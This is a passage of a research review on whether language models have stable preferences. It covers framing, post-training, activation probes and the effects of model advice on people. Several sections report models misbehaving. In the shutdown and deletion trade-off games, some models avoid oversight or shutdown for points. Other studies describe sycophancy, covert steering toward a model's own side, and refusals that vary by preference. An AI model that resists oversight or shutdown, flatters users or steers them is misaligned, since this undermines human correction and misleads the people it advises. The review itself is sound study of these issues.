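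This probably explains many of the largest shifts. For a tenth of the pairs, the ratio varied more than 22-fold on average across the models. The zero point can also move. Mistral Small 4 showed a strong preference against "no change" when writing a Reddit post, which alters every utility measured from that zero point. The calculation also ignores signs, so an outcome that goes from slightly good to equally bad appears unchanged.

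Dividing an outcome's utility by that of $1 million or $100 million avoids small denominators, and the ratio for human life then varied 1.89-fold at the median. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double, but a ratio of utilities doesn't measure how much money a life is worth. If each hundredfold increase in money adds 0.5 to its utility, a life whose utility rises from 2 to 2.5 becomes equivalent to a hundred times as much money, while the ratio of its utility to that of any fixed sum rises by only a quarter. Their list includes five sums from $1 to $100 million, so a better test would find the sum that a model values as much as a life in each context.

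The 2.47-fold figure therefore doesn't measure how much the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* would change. It also lacks a baseline, since the comparisons with paraphrases and different temperatures covered only the country rankings. Sampling error alone would make the largest of five ratios exceed the smallest. The changes in rank are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the zero point and because Trhlik and colleagues tested them against chance.

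### Changing a preference or writing in character

A model that picks one option in a Reddit post and another in a school essay may be choosing what suits each piece, much as a speechwriter can argue for and against the same policy without changing their mind. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects.

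Several details suggest that writing in character explains part of the effect. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a Reddit post, it ranked owing money higher than it did elsewhere and became more favourable to a housing market crash. These shifts are easier to understand as attitudes for a Reddit post than as new views about debt. Changing the task also significantly altered 31% of comparisons on the two more objective traits, life expectancy and democracy. Whether people live longer in Canada or France doesn't depend on who will read the answer, so at least some of the shift is not a change in what the model favours.

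Qwen3 30B's utility ratios also shifted less when it had to answer immediately, with a median shift of 1.36-fold, compared with 2.33-fold when it reasoned first. But 56% of outcomes still changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, compared with 70% with reasoning. In the country experiment, Llama 3.3 70B showed significant differences more often without reasoning, partly because its answers were less noisy. So the effect doesn't depend on the model drafting a post and then agreeing with it.

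Experimenters could also let the model finish the post and then ask, in the same conversation, which option it would choose if the decision were real. In a separate session, they could ask it to predict what a typical Reddit user would choose. If the model returned to its neutral choice after the post, and the choice in the post matched its prediction, the task would have changed what it wrote but not what it preferred.

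The distinction hardly matters to someone who publishes the article, since the article contains the same choice either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone who claims to know a model's values from its answers to bare questions.

### Trade-offs that respond to the stakes

An exchange rate makes sense only if a model responds to how much of each good is on offer. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested this in *Beyond Mimicry* with a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also has an unwelcome consequence for the model, such as a period of shutdown, a loss of computing power or a chance that its weights will be deleted. The prompt rates the severity of the consequence from 0 to 10. A sixth version instead offers free time for picking 2. Eight models played each version 50 times at every level.

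A model with a coherent trade-off should take the three points when the downside is small and give them up when it is large. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence met the study's standard for such a trade-off. Another 17 counted as weak trade-offs, and 26 showed none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the risk of deletion until it reached about 50%, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the points at any risk of deletion above zero and largely ignored the other consequences.

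The count is low partly because of the prompt, which gives the model the goal of maximising points. A model that always picks 3 may just be following instructions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same answer at every severity in all six versions, which is little evidence of what it would choose without that goal.

A gradual trade-off will also often fail the standard for coherence, while an abrupt switch passes easily. To qualify, the share of choices had to move in the same direction, or stay level, at each of the ten steps in severity. If a model's true rate of picking 3 falls by 5 percentage points per step around the 50% mark, then with 50 runs per level, the observed rate will rise by chance at about 31% of steps. Of the 17 combinations classed as weak, 12 had effects large enough for the top category but missed it because their pattern was irregular. Mikaelson and colleagues call some of their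 thresholds somewhat arbitrary.

Their follow-up is more informative about stability. They added one sentence saying that this was the final round, so a model no longer had any reason to protect its ability to earn points later. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed its choices. GPT-4o had accepted human oversight up to a severity of about 7, but now began to avoid it at about 4, even though oversight does not threaten future points. The effect of restricting GPT-5's capabilities was no longer statistically significant. That may only be because the follow-up used 10 runs per level instead of 50, since the estimated effect was only slightly weaker.

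### What a developer reports

Anthropic tests its models' preferences before release as part of its research on model welfare, which considers whether a model's interests might matter morally. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, it gave models pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 3,600 invented ones and had them choose one from each pair. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of the results, the best predictors of a model's choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult it judged a task to be. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more than any other model tested.

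Trhlik and colleagues cite the same system card as evidence that choices shift substantially with who is asking and how, although the test covered only Claude models and a narrow welfare scenario. *Model Welfare*, which also summarizes the card, reports that Mythos Preview was more resistant to nudging. The two findings are compatible, since a model can resist pressure better than its predecessors and still answer different people differently.

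Anthropic also asks models to choose between being more helpful to a user and receiving a benefit themselves. The commentary *fable and mythos model welfare* reports that Claude Mythos 5 was more willing than other recent models to choose helpfulness. When it explained its choices, it cited the user's benefit 73% of the time, compared with at most 48% for other models. The size of the stakes made very little difference. Choices like these would give the nearly flat curves that make exchange rates extreme, so it would be a mistake to calculate how much helpfulness Mythos 5 would give up for a given benefit.

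Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model's ratings of its own circumstances were mildly positive and highly consistent across repeated interviews. This consistency mainly rules out noise, and the interviews could still share a bias. The model's most frequent concern was one such bias, that it might answer positively only because of its training.

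## Evidence from training and from inside the models

Tests on a finished model can show that its preferences reverse, but rarely why. Researchers can learn more by comparing models before and after a stage of training, or by training a chosen preference into a model and checking what it learned. They can also read a model's internal activity while it answers, and change that activity to see whether the answer changes. Training experiments show what can make a preference unstable, though not necessarily what did so in a commercial model. Reading the activity shows what information is present when a model chooses, but only changing it shows whether that information affects the choice.

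### Before and after post-training

A base model has only learned to continue text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers its developers want. In 2023, *Instructed to Bias* reported that some human-like biases, including the decoy effect, were stronger in models that had undergone instruction tuning, a common form of post-training. Those models are now old, and any such comparison is weakened by the possibility that the base model isn't answering the question.

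Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave opinion-survey questions to three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, so the researchers did not count their answers as preferences. A bias that appears after post-training could therefore be new, or it could have existed already and become visible only once the model could answer the questions.

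Liu and colleagues therefore controlled the training. They chose questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree, and rewrote each training question in 25 ways. They varied each group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100%. On these questions, the models became more one-sided than their training data. For example, if 70% of the training answers were Democratic, a model would typically side with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions where it matched either group.

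This apparently learned political leaning often depended on the order of the options. When Liu and colleagues reversed the list but kept the numbers in ascending order, the effect of the training also reversed in most cases, so that more Democratic answers in the training data made a model side more with Republicans.

For example, if most Democrats choose option 1 in a two-option question, a model can learn either the content of that option or the number 1. If it learned the number, it switches to the Republican answer when the list is reversed. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect of training, in some cases greatly. Changing only the instructions, for instance by asking for the model's own view, made much less difference, so a test that only reworded the instructions would have made the preference look stable.

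This is an unusual response-form bias because the favoured number depends on the question. It may also reflect the training data more than what models can learn, since shuffling the options during training would have made the numbers useless as a shortcut. But the problem also appears outside these experiments, in the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of similar models, where reversing the options changed more answers than any other variation did.

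Liu and colleagues also had the trained models answer reasoning and mathematics questions, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models acquired some of the same leaning, even from written solutions to mathematics problems. Testing them with the options reversed would show whether they had acquired a view or only a habit of choosing certain numbers.

### The same leaning with different histories

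Two models can have the same leaning but differ in how easily it changes. The table covers versions of Llama 3.1 8B that favoured Democratic answers after two stages of training. It shows how often their answers switched from Democratic to Republican after each of two interventions.

| Leaning after the first stage | Prompt orders the Republican answer | Second stage's changes scaled down |
|---|---|---|
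| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

The models that had switched from Republican to Democratic were the hardest to move with a prompt but the easiest to move by partly undoing the last stage of training. This suggests that the last stage had covered up the earlier leaning without erasing it, which the models' answers alone would not have revealed. Stability under changes to the prompt is therefore poor evidence of stability under further training.

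### Preferences constructed by human raters

In much post-training, human raters compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this process relies on the false assumption that raters already have preferences to report. If raters construct their preferences while answering, the ratings will partly reflect the wording and layout of the task.

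Suppose raters judge advice about the disease problem, and their preferences shift with the wording, as they did among Tversky and Kahneman's students. A reward model trained to predict their ratings will reward the same shift, and the language model will learn to produce it. Collecting more ratings in the same way won't average the shift out.

This argument is about what could happen, and the evidence for it is indirect. Ghafouri and colleagues found that excluding the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large share, although removing the same number of raters at random would also change some close verdicts. The result also doesn't show that any model learned a framing effect from the ratings.

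To test the argument, researchers would need ratings of equivalent items in different wordings, with the order randomised and some items repeated in later sessions. They could then train two copies of one base model, one on ratings from people who saw a single wording and the other on ratings from people who saw both wordings together. If the first copy showed a larger framing effect, the raters probably passed it on. The comparison is necessary because a model could also learn framing effects from ordinary text, which records many choices people made when the options were described in a particular way.

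### Training in a risk attitude

Developers can also train a chosen preference directly. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to value a portfolio at

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent, and β measures aversion to risk. They set β to 0.0001 for one copy, which makes it almost neutral about risk, and to 0.0045 for the other. For each pair of portfolios, training moved the gap between the two logits towards a fixed multiple of the difference in V.

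Suppose portfolio A has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%, while B has a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%. A's value minus B's is 4 − 1080β, which is about 3.9 for the first copy and −0.9 for the second. Given how strongly each copy learned to prefer the higher-valued portfolio, the first should choose A 98% of the time and the second 35%.

On new pairs of portfolios, the copies' choices implied β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. These are close to the targets, but the reported standard errors put both targets outside the 95% confidence intervals. Buchanan and Foster state that the targets are inside them.

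Learning the right risk attitude did not make the copies consistent in other ways. Earlier versions, trained with a simpler objective, also came close to the target values of β but scored only 0.36 and 0.59 for independence of irrelevant alternatives. The final training also penalised the copies for reacting to an option's position or to an added, plainly worse portfolio, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.80.

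The new pairs of portfolios appeared in the same prompt template as the training pairs. Buchanan and Foster published checks with other wordings only for the original models, so we don't know from these checks whether the trained risk attitudes would hold under other wordings. The original Llama 3.1 8B's β varied with the prompt, from 0.0091 under the standard wording to 0.0058 under a light rewording and 0.00015 when the same figures appeared in a compact layout. That range is about twice the distance between the two trained attitudes. However, Llama's original preferences were very weak. Gemma 4 had much stronger ones, and its β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050.

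### Sharing money

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models in a dictator game, in which one player offers another a share of a sum of money. In this version, the first player keeps everything if the second refuses, so a player who cares only about money should offer nothing. Most of the models offered close to half, while Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little or nothing. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that GPT-4o was excessively cooperative in economic games.

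Cook and colleagues explain the even splits as inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. In their model, a player who offers a share p of the money values the result at

v = (1 − p) − g × max(1 − 2p, 0) − e × max(2p − 1, 0)

where g is the dislike of getting more than the other player and e the dislike of getting less. With $100 to divide and a g of 0.42, the human average that they cite, keeping everything is worth 58 and an even split is worth 50. With a g of 1.5, keeping everything is worth −50. Their estimates of g for the models that favoured even splits ranged from about 1.5 to 3.7.

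We shouldn't take the size of these estimates literally, because the offers alone can't determine g, e and the amount of noise. Raising all three together can leave the predicted offers exactly the same. But a preference for even splits still implies a g above 0.5, which is higher than the human average, because a player with a g below 0.5 does best by keeping everything.

The models may also have applied the rules of the better-known ultimatum game, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was partly that people commonly accept such offers. Gemma 3's explanation for offering almost nothing was that the other player would probably take it rather than get nothing. Neither explanation makes sense in this game, because a refusal costs the first player nothing, so some of the apparent generosity may be a mistaken precaution against refusal.

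Offers also depended on the model's role. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% of the money when it advised the player dividing it, and about 44% when it was that player. This need not be an inconsistency, since an adviser may reasonably put a client's interests first.

### The same payoffs in a currency trade

Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. The trader receives the reduced price if the buyer accepts and sells at the full market price if the buyer refuses. The discount corresponds to the share offered in the dictator game, so a trader who wants the most money should again offer no discount. Offers moved towards zero in this version, and those of the two Llama 4 models fell to zero.

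The payoffs are the same, but in the original game two players have to divide a shared sum, whereas the trader already owns the position. Many people who would split a shared windfall see no reason to give an institutional buyer a discount. The result shows that the models' generosity depends on the setting, but it isn't a clear violation of description invariance. A stricter test would describe a position that the trader and the buyer own jointly and must divide.

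### Pushing a model towards fairness

Cook and colleagues also changed the models' behaviour by altering their activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a network produces and the next layer uses. They ran pairs of prompts that differed by only a few words, such as one describing the model as a "rationally optimizing agent" and another describing it as a "fair and equitable agent". The difference between the two sets of activations gives a control vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations pushes the model towards self-interest, and subtracting it pushes the model towards fairness.

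They built the vectors entirely from versions of the currency trade, but the vectors also worked in the ordinary dictator game. Pushing towards self-interest generally lowered the offers, and pushing towards fairness raised them. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers when the push was extreme. The models therefore represent the contrast between fairness and self-interest in a similar way under two very different descriptions.

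This does not show that the models' original offers came from a stored attitude to fairness. The vector comes from explicit instructions to be selfish or fair, so adding it may work much like giving the instruction.

### Reading a value from the activations

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used each model's choices to fit a utility to each task. They then showed the models each task alone and trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict the task's utility.

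On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the tasks came from a new topic, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A similar probe on a separate model that only encodes text did worse, so the topic and wording of a task probably don't explain the whole result. Because the probe reads each task without the alternative, these models seem to represent something like a value before they compare tasks.

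In Gemma, that value also affects choices. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma then chose the first task about 99% of the time, and swapping the addition and subtraction lowered this to about 1%. A random direction had no effect. The same method did not shift Qwen's choices nearly as much, so the probe can read the value in Qwen, but the value may not determine what Qwen chooses.

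The values change with context, however. Adding "You adore cheese" to the prompt raised the scores of tasks about cheese, and such shifts closely matched the changes in what the models chose. When Gemma played an evil character, completed harmful tasks scored higher than harmless ones, the reverse of their usual order. In Qwen the gap only narrowed. The probe seems to measure how much the model favours a task in the current context rather than a permanent ranking. It may measure something broader than preference, since it also distinguishes true statements from false ones.

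Results from probes can be fragile. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) initially reported that a linear probe could predict with 84.5% accuracy which of two replies people preferred. When Kirin repeated the measurement on the same model and data, accuracy was about 61%. The probe predicted people's preferences rather than the model's own, but the drop is a good reason to repeat such measurements.

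### Testing for a value beneath the answer

A character or a stated love of cheese gives a model a reason to value tasks differently, so these shifts don't show what happens when only the description changes. To test that, researchers could take a pair of options where a model's choice reverses between gain and loss wordings, and compare a probe's scores for the options under each wording. If the scores stayed the same, the wording would be affecting the choice after the model had valued the options, and researchers might recover those values with a better question. If the scores reversed too, the model would have constructed different values from the two descriptions. Swapping the order of the options would be a useful comparison, because a pure position bias should change the choice without changing the scores.

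*Framing Matters* proposes an intervention for the same problem. The method compares a model's activations for a plain scenario with those for more and less vivid versions, and for versions that stress the short or the long term. It then removes the directions that these changes affect and pushes the activations towards the model's self-reported values. If the wording only distorts a value the model already has, this could make its choices more stable and more faithful to that value. But vivid or urgent language sometimes indicates how serious a situation is, and a model that no longer registers it could become more consistent by ignoring relevant information.

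## Effects on advice to people who are deliberating

In Zhang and colleagues' study of high-stakes advice, about a third of language models' recommendations changed with the wording. In one example, a student asks whether to quit a part-time job to prepare for an important exam. The student could describe the same odds as a 60% chance that quitting will lead to a good result or a 40% chance that it won't.

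A student who is worried about failing is probably more likely to mention the 40%. When loss wording changed the advice, the advice usually became more cautious, moving from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no". A worried student is therefore more likely to get a reply that supports the worry.

This is hard to notice from the tone of a reply. Three people rated 140 pairs of replies without knowing which wording had produced each one. They judged that the replies to loss wordings presented more risk and pushed the reader more firmly towards a decision, but found no clear difference in how certain the replies sounded.

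### Why the reply is not a second opinion

The harm depends on how much weight the student gives the reply. Suppose the student thinks there is a 50% chance that quitting is right, and expects the model to say yes 70% of the time if quitting is right and 30% if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a yes should raise the student's estimate to 70%. But suppose that with the hopeful wording, the model says yes 90% of the time if quitting is right and 60% if it is wrong. A yes should then raise the estimate only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If the wording alone determined the answer, a yes should not change the estimate.

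Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a closely related mistake. A person tells a chatbot their hypothesis, the chatbot replies with examples chosen to fit it, and the person treats these as independent evidence. Even someone who applies Bayes' rule perfectly will then grow more confident in their original hypothesis without getting closer to the truth.

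They tested this by asking 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three must be even. A chatbot then gave them further examples. When these came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% when an unmodified GPT-5.1 chose the examples. The unmodified model also raised people's confidence about as much as versions instructed to be sycophantic. However, it may simply have been giving typical examples, such as 8, 10, 12, rather than flattering people. The puzzle also has a correct answer, whereas the student's question may not.

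### People who have not made up their minds

A slanted reply matters most to someone still undecided, since a weak preference is easier to reverse. If people construct preferences while answering, as Slovic argues, the reply can also supply the considerations they use. The student may feel afterwards that the exam was always too risky, and have no earlier opinion to compare this with.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, ran an early test of this. In December 2022 they asked ChatGPT, in various wordings, whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for and sometimes against. They then showed each participant one of these answers and asked for a judgment on a specific dilemma. In one, pushing a stranger off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Of the participants who read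 advice in favour, 63% thought pushing was right, compared with 25% of those who read advice against.

Most participants did not notice this influence. When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80% said they would. But the judgments participants thought they would have made on their own still differed according to the advice they had read.

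The experiment can't show that wording caused ChatGPT's inconsistency, because it did not compare different wordings with repeats of the same one. The analysis included only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who answered both comprehension questions correctly. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), a follow-up with 1,269 participants, found the same influence on people. With ChatGPT's arguments included, 70% approved of pushing the stranger after advice in favour and 27% after advice against. With only the recommendation, the figures were 77% and 23%, so the advice influenced people even without arguments.

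Neither study had a group that received no advice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) included such a group, made up of 111 people in Japan, and compared it with 1,814 others who read advice written by GPT-4. The advice changed judgments about whether to divert the trolley with a switch. The group without advice had split almost evenly on that question.

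However, a close call was neither necessary nor sufficient for advice to have an effect. About 22% of the group without advice approved of pushing the stranger, and advice did not significantly change that share, although it had in the American studies. A similar share of the group without advice preferred a male surgeon with 20 years' experience to a female surgeon with 30, and advice had its largest effect on this choice. Ikeda also found that people who are generally afraid of making wrong decisions were more influenced by advice, whether from ChatGPT or an expert. Trust in AI did not explain who was influenced.

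### Do models recommend what they prefer?

If models have stable preferences, these could affect their advice even when the wording stays the same. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, using five models from two developers, which they do not name. They first asked each model to choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and separately to rank 36 of them. The ranking derived from the pairwise choices correlated with the direct ranking at 0.91 or 0.92 in every model.

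In new sessions, the models advised a user who was deciding where to donate. When they recommended one of two options, their recommendations correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When they advised on how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

The same preferences hardly affected how well the models worked. In one test, the models answered questions about short passages, and correct answers would supposedly earn money for one of the recipients. Two models were more accurate when the money went to a recipient they preferred, but by less than one percentage point (for example, 89.5% compared with 88.9%). Another model showed signs of the opposite pattern, and the other two showed no significant relationship. Preferences had no significant effect on longer tasks that required web searches or solving security puzzles, but these tests used only ten recipients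 per model and could have missed a small effect.

These results support calling the models' leanings preferences, but less strongly than the correlations suggest, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are very similar questions. A model could answer both by judging which recipient does more good. The prompt for donation advice also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own leanings. The performance tests count against the idea that these models try to benefit the recipients they favour, but they are not strong evidence against preferences, since a conscientious employee works just as hard for a client they dislike.

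A refusal to advise can reflect a preference. Without prompts designed to prevent refusals, all five models refused more often when a choice involved less-preferred recipients. In three of the models, 96% to 99% of refusals about the most-preferred recipients described the choice as personal, compared with 51% to 61% for the least-preferred ones. A user who sees only one refusal would probably take it as neutral.

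### Leading questions and false assumptions

A gain wording and a loss wording describe the same probability, so a good adviser should normally treat them alike. But a model should answer a question with a false presupposition differently from one that states the facts accurately. If a patient asks how soon they can stop a treatment "now that it has failed", and it hasn't failed, the model should correct the mistake before giving any advice.

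Leading questions fall in between. "Is this myocarditis?" suggests one diagnosis without stating anything false. According to *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), people seeking treatment advice often ask chatbots leading questions, many of them about inappropriate treatments. Some assumptions are also hard to check. *ELEPHANT* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks how to approach a "difficult coworker" when the model has no other information about the coworker.

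Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, studied mainly leading questions. They wrote roughly 54,000 variants of questions on 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and robotics, keeping the facts of each case fixed. In one legal case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and doesn't know which office to name. Experts had classified this as a question about courts. Some variants asked whether it was a courts question, and others asked whether it was a consumer question. Some added a detail that seemed to support one answer, such as the person's dissatisfaction with the shop.

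Nine open-weight models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, answered without reasoning first. In the multiple-choice version, they were right 55% to 62% of the time when the question was neutral, 70% to 90% when it favoured the correct answer and 48% to 62% when it favoured a wrong one. Naming a wrong answer lowered accuracy much more than mentioning a misleading detail. Llama 3.1 8B was right 34% of the time when the question named a wrong answer, and 77% when it only included a detail that pointed towards one.

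Kim and colleagues also counted the cases in which a model answered every variant correctly. Models did this in between 1.4% and 35.2% of cases in the multiple-choice version. In the yes/no version, no model did this in any case, although the models answered 52% to 61% of individual questions correctly.

A model that always gives the same wrong answer also fails, so these figures don't measure how often answers changed. The yes/no standard is also strict. Each case had at least 54 questions, and a model that got each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would answer all 54 correctly in 6% of cases. Some of the questions are confusing, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" The gap between questions that favour the right answer and those that favour a wrong one is better evidence that the wording matters.

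In the robotics cases, GPT-4.1 mini directed a simulated household robot and completed an average of 55% of the required steps when the instructions leaned towards the right interpretation, and 52% when they leaned towards a wrong one. It completed the whole task under every wording in 14% and 8.6% of cases, respectively. These results don't show how the largest current models would do, especially if they reason first.

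### Separating wording from sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user or flatter them, for example by following an opinion the user has expressed. A wording effect can occur even when the user has expressed no opinion. To tell them apart, an experiment has to vary the user's stated opinion and the wording independently. The table gives invented figures for how often a model tells the student to quit.

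| Wording | Student leans towards quitting | No leaning stated | Student leans towards staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of success | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 40% chance of not succeeding | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The student's opinion changes the rate by 40 percentage points (across each row), which is sycophancy, and the wording changes it by 20 points (down each column). The wording has the same effect whether or not the student states a leaning. If that effect had disappeared when the student stated one, the model would probably have been using the wording to guess what the student wanted.

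*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most studies report a single rate at which answers flip, which can hide separate effects. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) compares how models respond to a suggestion when it is attributed to the user, another AI or the model itself. A model that follows the suggestion equally often in all three cases is not specifically deferring to the user.

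The model's own leaning can also affect its advice. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, separated this from sycophancy using 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first made six models pick a side. In new sessions, users then asked about the same question while leaning one way or the other, and two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where positive scores favour the side the model had picked. If s is the score when the user leans towards the model's side and t the score when the user leans against it, then

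own influence = (s + t)/2

user's influence = (s − t)/2

If a model scores +3 and +1, its own influence is 2 and the user's is 1, so its own position counts for more than the user's.

All six models could argue convincingly for either side when asked to, but they differed when a user wanted help thinking a question through. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 leaned more towards its own side. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B were alike in giving no verdict in about 88% of replies, but when forced to choose, Muse had taken a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%.

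A model that follows the user can still have a leaning of its own. A linear probe on Ministral's activations was 88% accurate at identifying which side the model itself had picked on policy questions, compared with a baseline of 53%. Pushing the activations against the models' own side reversed the replies of two of the three open-weight models, but they could still argue for whichever side they were told to.

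Pradhan and colleagues also found one-sided criticism of the user's position in 46% of replies when the user disagreed with the model's side and 16% when the user agreed. Of all these critical replies, 85% never stated a view as the model's own. Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering, but it doesn't show an intention to hide anything, since a reply can criticise an argument without saying "I think". The study used only one template for each way of asking, so we don't know whether the models would pick the same side under other wordings.

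### Does slanted advice distort decisions?

One large trial suggests that people often benefit from advice even when it is sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30 tasks, including investing, donating and forecasting. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to the decision. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to move people further apart.

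In tasks with correct answers, the chatbot also made people more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to be agreeable and take this into account. When they made the chatbot much more sycophantic, it brought people's views together less but still did not push them apart.

This is evidence against the fear that chatbots simply entrench what people already think. It is less reassuring about the effects of wording, because the student can discount a reply that seems too agreeable but has no obvious reason to discount one that depends on a 40% figure. People who lean in opposite directions will also end up closer together if a model pulls everyone towards its own position, so in tasks without a correct answer, convergence alone doesn't show that the advice was good.

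The effects may also be worse in personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that models endorse users' actions more often than people do, and that such replies can make users less willing to repair a conflict. Warning people about this may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less and consider it less objective. The banner did not significantly change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends, though the results do not rule out a small effect.

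None of these trials tests whether a person's wording affects their decision through the model's advice. A direct test would randomly assign people the 60% or the 40% wording, have some of them consult a model using that wording, and compare their decisions with those of people who read the same wording but didn't consult a model. Without the second group, the experiment couldn't separate the wording's effect through the model from its direct effect on the person.

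### A two-frame check

The student can run a small version of the model experiments by asking the question in four new conversations, with any memory feature switched off:

1. There is a 60% chance that quitting will lead to a good result. Should I quit or keep my job?
2. There is a 60% chance that quitting will lead to a good result. Should I keep my job or quit?
3. There is a 40% chance that quitting will not lead to a good result. Should I quit or keep my job?
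4. There is a 40% chance that quitting will not lead to a good result. Should I keep my job or quit?

The prompts should otherwise be identical and not reveal which way the student is leaning. Some users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) phrase their questions neutrally for this reason.

If the answer changes with the wording, the decision may be a close call, or the prompt may leave out something important. If it changes with the order of the options, the model is probably reacting to position, which also suggests it has no strong preference. A single odd answer may be noise. If two answers to an identical prompt differ about 7% of the time, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 14% of sets of four answers will contain a disagreement by chance. Repeating each prompt a few times would help rule out noise.

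The student should then identify the fact that would decide the matter, which here is the chance of a good result if the student keeps the job. None of the four prompts gives it. If quitting would cost $6,000 in wages and a good result is worth $40,000 to the student, quitting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a good result by more than 15 percentage points. With a 60% chance after quitting, the chance while working would have to be below 45%. The student might learn more from a practice exam taken during a normal working week than from another conversation with the model.

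Putting both the 60% and the 40% in one prompt takes less effort, and Zhang and colleagues found that it removed most of the inconsistency. But the model could then recommend quitting every time without anyone noticing that the comparison with keeping the job is missing.

The evidence that looking for more facts protects people from framing is weak. Chandramouli and Gernand also gave their scenarios to 198 students, who could open up to four cards of information before choosing. When students opened at most one card, they chose the sure option 19 points less often in the loss scenarios than in the gain scenarios. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. However, the students chose how many cards to open, and the gain and loss scenarios covered different topics.

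The check takes at least four conversations instead of one, and twelve if the student asks each question three times. That is reasonable for a decision about a job or planned surgery, but not for urgent symptoms.

It also misses any bias that all four prompts share. A bias towards inaction would favour keeping the job every time, so it is worth adding a version in which the student has already given notice but could still withdraw it. Reversing the question alone would not reveal a bias like the verdict attachment that Huang found in GPT-5.6-Luna. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' moral verdicts were fairly robust to superficial changes, more sensitive to the story's point of view, and most sensitive to how the prompt asked for a verdict.

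A model can become more consistent in its answers and also more likely to accept the user's assumptions. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training a model on moral arguments it had scored itself cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options from 14.3% to 6.6%. During the same training, the rate at which the model accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%.

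Four matching replies also come from the same model, so they are not four independent opinions. A student who treats them as independent will gain the same false confidence the check was meant to prevent. If the replies disagree, the student may be tempted to keep the one they like best, so it helps to decide in advance to resolve any disagreement by finding the missing fact before acting.

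## Effects on negotiation and buying for someone else

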